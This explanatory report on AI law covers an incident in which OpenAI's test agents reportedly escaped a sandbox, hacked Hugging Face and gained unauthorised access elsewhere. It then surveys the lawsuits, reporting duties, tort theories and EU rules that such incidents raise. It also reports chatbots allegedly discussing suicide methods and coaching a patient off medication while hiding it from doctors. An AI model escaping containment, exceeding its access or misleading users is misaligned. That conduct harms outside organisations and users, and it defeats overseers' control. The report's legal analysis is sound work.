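Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text mostly supports him, though he was running for Congress at the time and had reason to want the veto to look like a mistake.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of facts that gave them a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The term covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in certain ways, which included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The breach fits both descriptions, and neither requires injury or deception.

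The weak point in Wiener's claim is the phrase about risk. SB 1047 defined critical harms as those on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one technology company did not demonstrably increase the risk of harm that severe, which is close to the argument it has under SB 53. But it would have had few other arguments and only 72 hours to decide, so its lawyers would probably have advised it to report.

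The bill required a safety protocol and a means of shutting a model down before training began, so these duties would have applied to an unreleased model. But its ban on unreasonably risky use exempted training and reasonable evaluation. A court would have had to decide whether running this test in this sandbox, with the filters off, was reasonable. If OpenAI had broken the law and caused harm, the maximum fine for any model the bill covered would have been more than $10 million.

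Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, made the larger claim to Mission Local that the bill's mandatory audits and other duties could have helped prevent incidents like this one. That claim is harder to assess. An auditor might have noticed the weakness in the sandbox, but the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

### The European duty to report serious incidents

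The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, without undue delay, to the European Commission's AI Office. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
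- serious harm to property or the environment.

The breach caused no deaths, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. The other two results are more plausible. If the agents reached Europeans' personal data, they may have caused a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. When OpenAI made its announcement in July, it was still unclear whether anyone had taken Hugging Face customers' data. Lawyers could also argue over whether breaking into a company's servers seriously harms its property. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches more directly, giving companies five days to report one after they learn that their model was involved.

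All of this assumes that the duty applies to a model nobody outside the company can use. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so on a plain reading it had no obligations under the act for that model until release. The opposing argument is that the act also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. A duty to manage risks during development would be odd if the developer didn't have to report one that materialised. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so an unreleased version might count as part of a model already on sale.

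OpenAI would have the better case for a wholly new model, because the exemption is explicit and the argument against it depends on inference. Its case would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in Europe. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, after the breach. Arnold and Llerena think the European duty could benefit Americans, because the act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it. The US government could therefore learn about some incidents at American companies from the Commission.

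### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to laws much older than SB 53. In October 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring, his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". After the breach, the office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance.

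The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Conduct is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to find a customer who believed the deception and lost money. In *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, his office stressed that legislators chose broad language to cover new forms of misconduct as well as familiar ones.

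Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, broke its internal policies, and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. He also claims that the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems violated the law. The claim about OpenAI's assurances tests whether a company can be sued for breaking a voluntary safety promise, which legal scholars had discussed mostly in theory.

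A public nuisance is something that harms or interferes with a whole community or many people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Courts also weigh the harm against the conduct's social value. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Florida had used the same legal theory in a June suit over ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026).

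Nuisance looks like the harder claim to prove. The agents attacked a limited number of organisations, so California has to show that the danger to everyone else was serious enough to count as a nuisance. The state argues in its complaint that the next attack could hit almost anything that runs on a computer or connects to the internet. A judge might find that too speculative. The deception claim is more concrete because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with the company's own records.

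The complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents over 80 times as evidence of a wider danger. Nobody has confirmed that these were 80 separate cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the breach as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest 80 attacks on outsiders. Some were serious if the state is right that agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June and that others obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

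California wants an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could also count a violation for each person a misleading statement reached, which would produce a far larger sum. But the injunction probably matters more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

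Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said in Detrow and Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the lawsuit could also give the state the fuller account that SB 53 did not provide, because each side must hand over evidence in discovery. A settlement could end the case before much of that account became public.

OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He told the Associated Press that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If other labs have found the same problem, that could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal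 for the industry, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that models hacking through their own infrastructure to reach a goal had been a focus of their work at the company.

No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported. The latest reported development was Bonta repeating his accusations in a newsletter, which Reuters covered on 22 November in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

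Other authorities have moved more slowly. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the breach. A coalition of attorneys general told the company that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry, but such inquiries can take years, according to Detrow and Myrow. Federal prosecutors could in principle use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but it generally requires someone to have gained access intentionally. That is hard to show when agents chose a target that no employee had given them.

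### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious events, such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, warning that such rules could become a "moat" that protects established developers from newer ones. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it opposed state rules in 2025. The worry would be modest if the new duties applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, and more serious if legislators later extended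 them to smaller companies.

Monitoring would fill a gap, because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. But monitoring would mainly create a record inside the company, which the state would see only if legislators also changed the definition of a reportable incident.

The request came ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, which left almost no time for a new bill. In September, Mission Local still described SB 53 in the form Governor Newsom had signed. His office told the newspaper that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the yearly review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the law. Legislators would have to review the definition of a critical safety incident themselves.

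## Liability for AI harm in courts and legislatures

If California wins its suit against OpenAI, the penalties will go to public funds. Hugging Face and any customers whose data the agents took would have to sue separately to recover their losses. Such cases fall under tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants tort law to play a much larger role in reducing AI risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he claims that most of the expected harm from AI (the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He wants developers to bear the cost of that risk through strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, introduces him as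 mainly a scholar of climate change law, and his proposal works a little like a carbon tax. A company that pays for all the harm it risks has a reason to find the cheapest way to reduce it, so officials don't have to identify that method themselves.

### What existing law requires of developers

American tort law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, and it already applies to AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes a duty of care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used its products. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus event, lists what a plaintiff generally has to show in a negligence case: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between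 the failure and the injury.

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues discussed a hypothetical scenario that resembles the Hugging Face breach. Researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. In another scenario, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought a careless developer could plausibly be liable in both, but courts had decided few if any cases about general-purpose models.

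Judges and juries know little about testing AI models, so they look for standards that others have set. If a defendant broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat this as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If a developer broke SB 53 by ignoring its own safety framework, a victim's lawyers could therefore use the violation as evidence of negligence. That argument would be stronger after a disaster on the scale SB 53 addresses than after a smaller one. Obeying the law is usually not a complete defence unless a legislature has said so.

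Courts also treat a failure to follow industry custom as evidence of negligence. There are so few frontier developers that the defendants largely set the custom themselves. A 1932 case limits how far this protects them. Tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners even though it was not yet customary to supply radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. For the same reason, OpenAI's point that all the major labs have found the same problem with their agents would not settle a negligence case.

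Courts impose strict liability for some activities they consider abnormally dangerous, so people who carry them out must pay for injuries even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same category. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much value it has for society. Frontier development might qualify, since few companies do it and the risks could be large. But judges rarely add activities to the category, and they usually refuse to apply this rule to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it.

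A plaintiff can also sue over a defective product. Product liability combines strict liability with rules closer to negligence, and the mix varies by state. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that the few courts to consider whether software is a product have mostly said it is not, unless it is part of a physical product such as a car. If a chatbot is a product, its maker may be liable for an unsafe design or a missing warning.

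### The Hand formula

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. The court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

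Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on more testing before releasing a model. Without the tests, there is a 2% chance that criminals will use the model in an attack that costs outsiders $300 million. The tests would cut that chance to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $3 million. A developer that skipped the tests would be negligent, because they cost less than they save. If they cost $4 million, it could skip them without being negligent.

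Even after the tests, the expected loss is $3 million. Under negligence the victims bear this loss, because the developer has taken reasonable care. Under strict liability the developer bears it, and would cancel the release if it expected to make only $1 million. Cancelling may be a mistake if users would have gained far more than they paid, as they might from a model that speeds up medical research. A government could subsidise the research instead of excusing the developer from liability.

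Strict liability also means the victim doesn't have to prove what the developer should have done differently. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil names the need to prove negligence as one of the two main gaps in current law. A court can find out whether a company ran a test that its rivals ran, but it can't easily judge whether the company should have trained the model by another method or waited a year for someone to invent a better one.

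### Why liability deters too little, and Weil's remedy

The other gap is the limited availability of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Weil relies on them because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion and a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million. At most one of these happens, and the developer is strictly liable for either.

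| | Expected harm to others | Expected payment under compensation alone | Expected payment with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | $1,000 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Smaller accident | $10 million | $10 million | $990 million |
| Total | $1,010 million | $30 million | $1,010 million |

If the developer owes only compensation, it expects to pay only about 3% of the harm it risks, because a catastrophe would cost it $20 billion and victims would bear the other $980 billion. A $100 million safeguard that halved both risks would prevent $505 million in expected harm to other people but save the developer only $15 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

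Weil proposes charging the developer for the risk of catastrophe when the smaller accident happens. The shortfall in expected payments is $980 million and the accident has a 10% chance of happening, so the court would award $9.8 billion in punitive damages on top of $100 million in compensation. The developer's expected payment would then equal the expected harm. The safeguard would now save the developer $505 million, so the developer would buy it.

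Punitive damages for a small accident help prevent a catastrophe only if the two have a common cause. A developer might otherwise spend money preventing embarrassing small accidents, which serve as warnings, and neglect the larger danger. Weil concedes this in an online discussion of the proposal. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. A family suing over a chatbot's medical advice probably could not make a good case for such damages, but Hugging Face could, because better containment and monitoring would also help against agents with worse aims.

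The formula has two serious difficulties. First, a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would cut the punitive award by nine-tenths. Second, the US Constitution limits such awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in this example is 98 times the compensation. Part of the Court's concern was fair notice, which a statute would provide by announcing the formula in advance, but that might not be enough.

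Insurance is meant to ensure that a developer can pay. A startup with $50 million would ignore a possible bill of $9.9 billion much as the larger company ignores the trillion. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then have a commercial reason to investigate those capabilities before setting a premium. But California and New York don't let companies insure against punitive damages, on the principle that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. Legislators would have to change that rule too.

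The panel that Keith covered discussed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model for compulsory insurance. Under the act, American nuclear plants carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if a serious accident exceeds that cover. The act also caps the industry's total liability, which makes the risk easier to insure but leaves the largest losses with the public, so it addresses only part of Weil's concern.

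### Objections to relying on liability

van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a supporting role and would choose regulation if they had to choose. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability is the more direct answer to the core policy problem of frontier AI. They agree about many of the strengths of tort law. Courts can adapt to new technology one case at a time, and an industry may find it harder to influence judges in 50 states than a single agency. They differ more about how much its weaknesses matter.

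Causation is an obstacle to liability. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. Independent researchers linked a May 2026 attack on the software registry RubyGems to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. Even when a victim can identify the model, dividing the blame is harder if a business built its agent on an open model, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out.

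Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the victim still has to show whose system caused the damage. A legislature can make that easier by requiring companies to keep and disclose records, or by shifting the burden of proof. The objection is weaker when agents run on the developer's own computers, as they did in the Hugging Face breach, and stronger when a criminal has downloaded an open model.

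Developers also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. A court usually won't hold a defendant liable for an unforeseeable injury, and unforeseeable misuse by someone else can break the causal chain. OpenAI has used this defence against a woman who claims that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

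The defence that a harm was unforeseeable is weaker for autonomous agents. Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its exact course, and developers have published warnings about agents that hack. After July 2026, no frontier developer can plausibly claim that an agent breaking out of a test was unimaginable. Outcomes in misuse cases are harder to predict, because courts also use foreseeability to reject claims they think would be bad for society. Courts in different states have already reached opposite results on claims against gun manufacturers whose customers commit shootings.

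Judges sometimes limit liability for very large losses because they think an enormous bill would be unfair. Weil's punitive damages partly avoid this problem because they apply to smaller accidents, but a judge may also find a $9.8 billion award unfair. For some losses, nobody can sue. An AI system that distorts an election, for example, slightly harms millions of people, none of whom has an obvious claim for damages.

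A tort case can take years, and sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment. Most viable claims settle, which compensates the victim but doesn't clarify what the law requires of other developers. Companies that expect to still be solvent when a judgment comes start taking precautions when they expect lawsuits, long before anyone wins one. This incentive is weaker for a startup with little to lose, or for a developer that believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry.

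### The chatbot suits

Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case in October 2024, suing Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that Character Technologies neither alerted a parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026).

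The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 the judge let most of it continue, including product liability claims about the app's design. She distinguished the design from the ideas the chatbot expressed, and she was not prepared at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. This was one court's preliminary ruling, but it gave later plaintiffs a response to the argument that software isn't a product. In early 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and those of other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

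Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each and hoped to resolve all legal claims against it in bankruptcy court, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Those claims include suits by Kentucky, which alleged that the company's chatbots led children into self-harm, and by Pennsylvania (CBS News).

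CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems for the bankruptcy. The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly on computing and staff. Claimants against a bankrupt company may have to share whatever is left, but the families who settled had a second defendant, Google, that could easily pay.

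Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They say that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, discouraged him from seeking help and discussed methods of suicide with him. *Raine v. OpenAI* combines product liability claims over design and missing warnings with a negligence claim. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and says that he broke its terms of use and got around its safeguards.

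Product liability claims over GPT-4o were still accumulating in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit that joined a coordinated group of these claims that month. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and told her not to mention it to a doctor. Their lawyers rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models' behavior. The Model Spec does not let users override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but it gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed. OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint in court but said it had since discontinued the model.

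Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, with many claims similar to those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Most of these cases involve a company's own users, who at least know which chatbot they used. Weil's proposal is aimed more at people who aren't users, whose cases are harder to prove.

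### Two European directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

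The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, still gives claimants much of the same help. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and defines software, including AI systems, as a product, a question American courts are still debating. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If a company refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

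The directive is much narrower than Weil's proposal. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company like Hugging Face could not use it, and in any case OpenAI had not placed the unreleased model on the market. A developer can also usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence in some cases. Frontier developers, who often learn what a model can do after release, will probably rely on this defence.

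### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a liability law for AI, but legislators have put forward three proposals that differ in whom they protect.

| | AI LEAD Act | CLAIM Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Injured parties and federal and state attorneys general | Third parties harmed by AI | Federal and state attorneys general, with civil and criminal liability for hacking |
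| Whom | Developers and, in some cases, deployers | Developers | Developers and operators of AI agents |
| For what | Harm from a defective AI product | Harm that developers' agents cause | Hacking by an agent |
| Stage | Introduced in September 2025 | Draft of October 2026 | Introduced in October 2026 |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsor the AI LEAD Act. Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the bill would class AI systems as products. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the drafters adapted an older model law on product liability, replacing "manufacturing" with the development of the system. A plaintiff could sue over a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. PolicyRisk,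 a site that summarises bills, notes that a violation of safety law would count as a defect, and that a developer would have some protection if a deployer had made a major unauthorised change. The bill would leave stricter state laws in force. By August 2026, it had gained two more sponsors but had not received a recorded vote.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. Of the three, it is therefore the closest in subject to Weil's concern with people who never agreed to take the risk.

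Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act in response to the recent attacks by agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access, and the bill would extend it to someone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Days earlier, in an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley had written of companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion". The bill's standard for developers is stricter, because a lack of reasonable care is easier to prove than recklessness.

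Of the three bills, this last one would best fit the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI knew its agents could hack because it was testing that ability, so the dispute would be over whether its sandbox and monitoring were reasonable safeguards. Under the AI LEAD Act, OpenAI could argue that it had never deployed the unreleased model. As reported, none of the three bills includes compulsory insurance or Weil's formula for punitive damages.

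Liability has one political advantage over regulation in Washington. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, but that his administration has embraced legal liability as a way of enforcing AI safety. Companies are already trying to pass the cost of liability on to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes. Such a term can limit what a customer recovers from the provider, but it doesn't bind a third party whose computers the system breaks into.

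## The European Union's code of practice and technical standards

To decide whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable, judges and regulators have to find out what a careful developer does. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties and leaves most of that detail to a code of practice and technical standards. Independent experts drafted the code, which covers general-purpose models. European standards bodies are writing the standards, mainly for AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring. The code came out ten weeks late, but the duties it explains still began on schedule. The first of the standards did not take effect until October 2026, after legislators had postponed the duties that depend on them to December 2027 and August 2028.

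### What the act, the code and the standards each do

The AI Act requires every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the act presumes when more than 10^25 operations are used in training. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models from theft and attack.

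Article 55 is short and doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. The code of practice is meant to supply these details, and under the act a developer can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to convince the European Commission that it complies by other means.

A harmonised standard has a stronger effect. If a company follows one, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. This "presumption of conformity" begins when the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, not when the standards bodies publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission lists a standard after checking that it accurately reflects the law.

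Legislators confirmed the difference in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They wrote in its recitals that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. They also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

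| | AI Act | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request |
| Whom it binds | Every company it covers | Nobody, though companies can sign it | Nobody, though companies can follow them |
| What following it gives a company | Protection from fines | An accepted way to show compliance | A presumption of conformity |

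The act also lets the Commission change some technical details, including the 10^25 threshold, through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, by contrast, only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions.

### How the experts drafted the code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of her vice-chairs.

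The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code of practice, and the other participants commented on it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) counts over 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. These stakeholders didn't vote, so anyone who wanted a change had to persuade the chairs and vice-chairs, who in turn needed a text that the Commission would accept and companies would sign.

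The experts published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they say they focused on streamlining and simplifying the text. The safety chapter shrank from 16 commitments in that draft to 10 in the final version.

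Participants could comment through a survey and in working group meetings. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists separate workshops for developers among the sources of feedback. These were held because only developers could say whether a proposed test was feasible, but they also let the companies comment in private on the rules being written for them.

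### Which risks count as systemic

The first draft listed six systemic risks that developers had to address: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, only four were compulsory. Discrimination had moved to a list of risks for developers to consider, which also included other threats to fundamental rights. Automated AI research was now listed as one of the capabilities that might make another risk worse.

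The chairs didn't say whose comments produced which change, but the public positions are fairly clear. Developers and their trade groups wanted a short list limited to risks that arise from a model's capabilities. A model that helps design a nerve agent is dangerous whoever has it, whereas discrimination mostly depends on whether someone uses the model to screen tenants or job applicants, and the AI Act has separate rules for those uses. Civil society groups replied that the act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting in protest in March 2025. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act told the Commission that a code could not make part of the act optional.

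The final text is a compromise. It keeps the four compulsory risks, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises as weapons, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But developers must also list other risks their model could pose, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. The campaigners therefore won a duty to look for discrimination, but developers decide whether what they find is serious enough to act on.

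Axel Voss, a German conservative, and other members of Parliament were still unhappy. They wrote in a letter that the code narrowed the act and that Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes, although most developers had reportedly received the full text. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes the letter and the opposite complaint from CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, which said the final text was overly prescriptive and went beyond the act.

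### Whether outsiders must test the model

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't require evaluation by anyone else. One of the act's recitals mentions "internal or independent external testing, as appropriate". The first draft of the code called for independent experts to assess risks throughout a model's life, but left developers room to decide when that was appropriate. The third draft required an outside risk assessment before release, unless the model was sufficiently safe or the developer had looked for a qualified assessor and failed to find one.

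Trade groups objected that the third draft's requirement for outside risk assessment created a duty the act did not contain. AI safety researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to keep it, because a company under pressure to release a model has reasons to test it less rigorously. The chairs kept the requirement in the final text but narrowed it, so that outside evaluators have to test the model rather than assess its risks more generally. They may find that a model can write working attack code, but the developer still judges how likely anyone is to use that capability and whether the safeguards are enough.

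Both exceptions also remained. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception seems fair while evaluators are so scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help new ones get started.

Like California's SB 53, the rest of the safety chapter lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Each developer writes a safety framework that divides risk into tiers based on what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues note that at least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has reached, and that the developer must estimate when one of its models will reach them. Unlike in California, the developer must send its framework and a report on each model to a regulator that can tell it the work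 isn't good enough.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

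Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55. The Commission argues that signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty, while CCIA Europe says it leaves signatories with a heavier burden than their competitors. Who is right depends on how the AI Office treats companies that haven't signed. If it accepts thin evidence from Meta, signatories such as OpenAI and Google will have promised more than they needed to. If it demands a full account of every risk and test, signing will look like the easier option.

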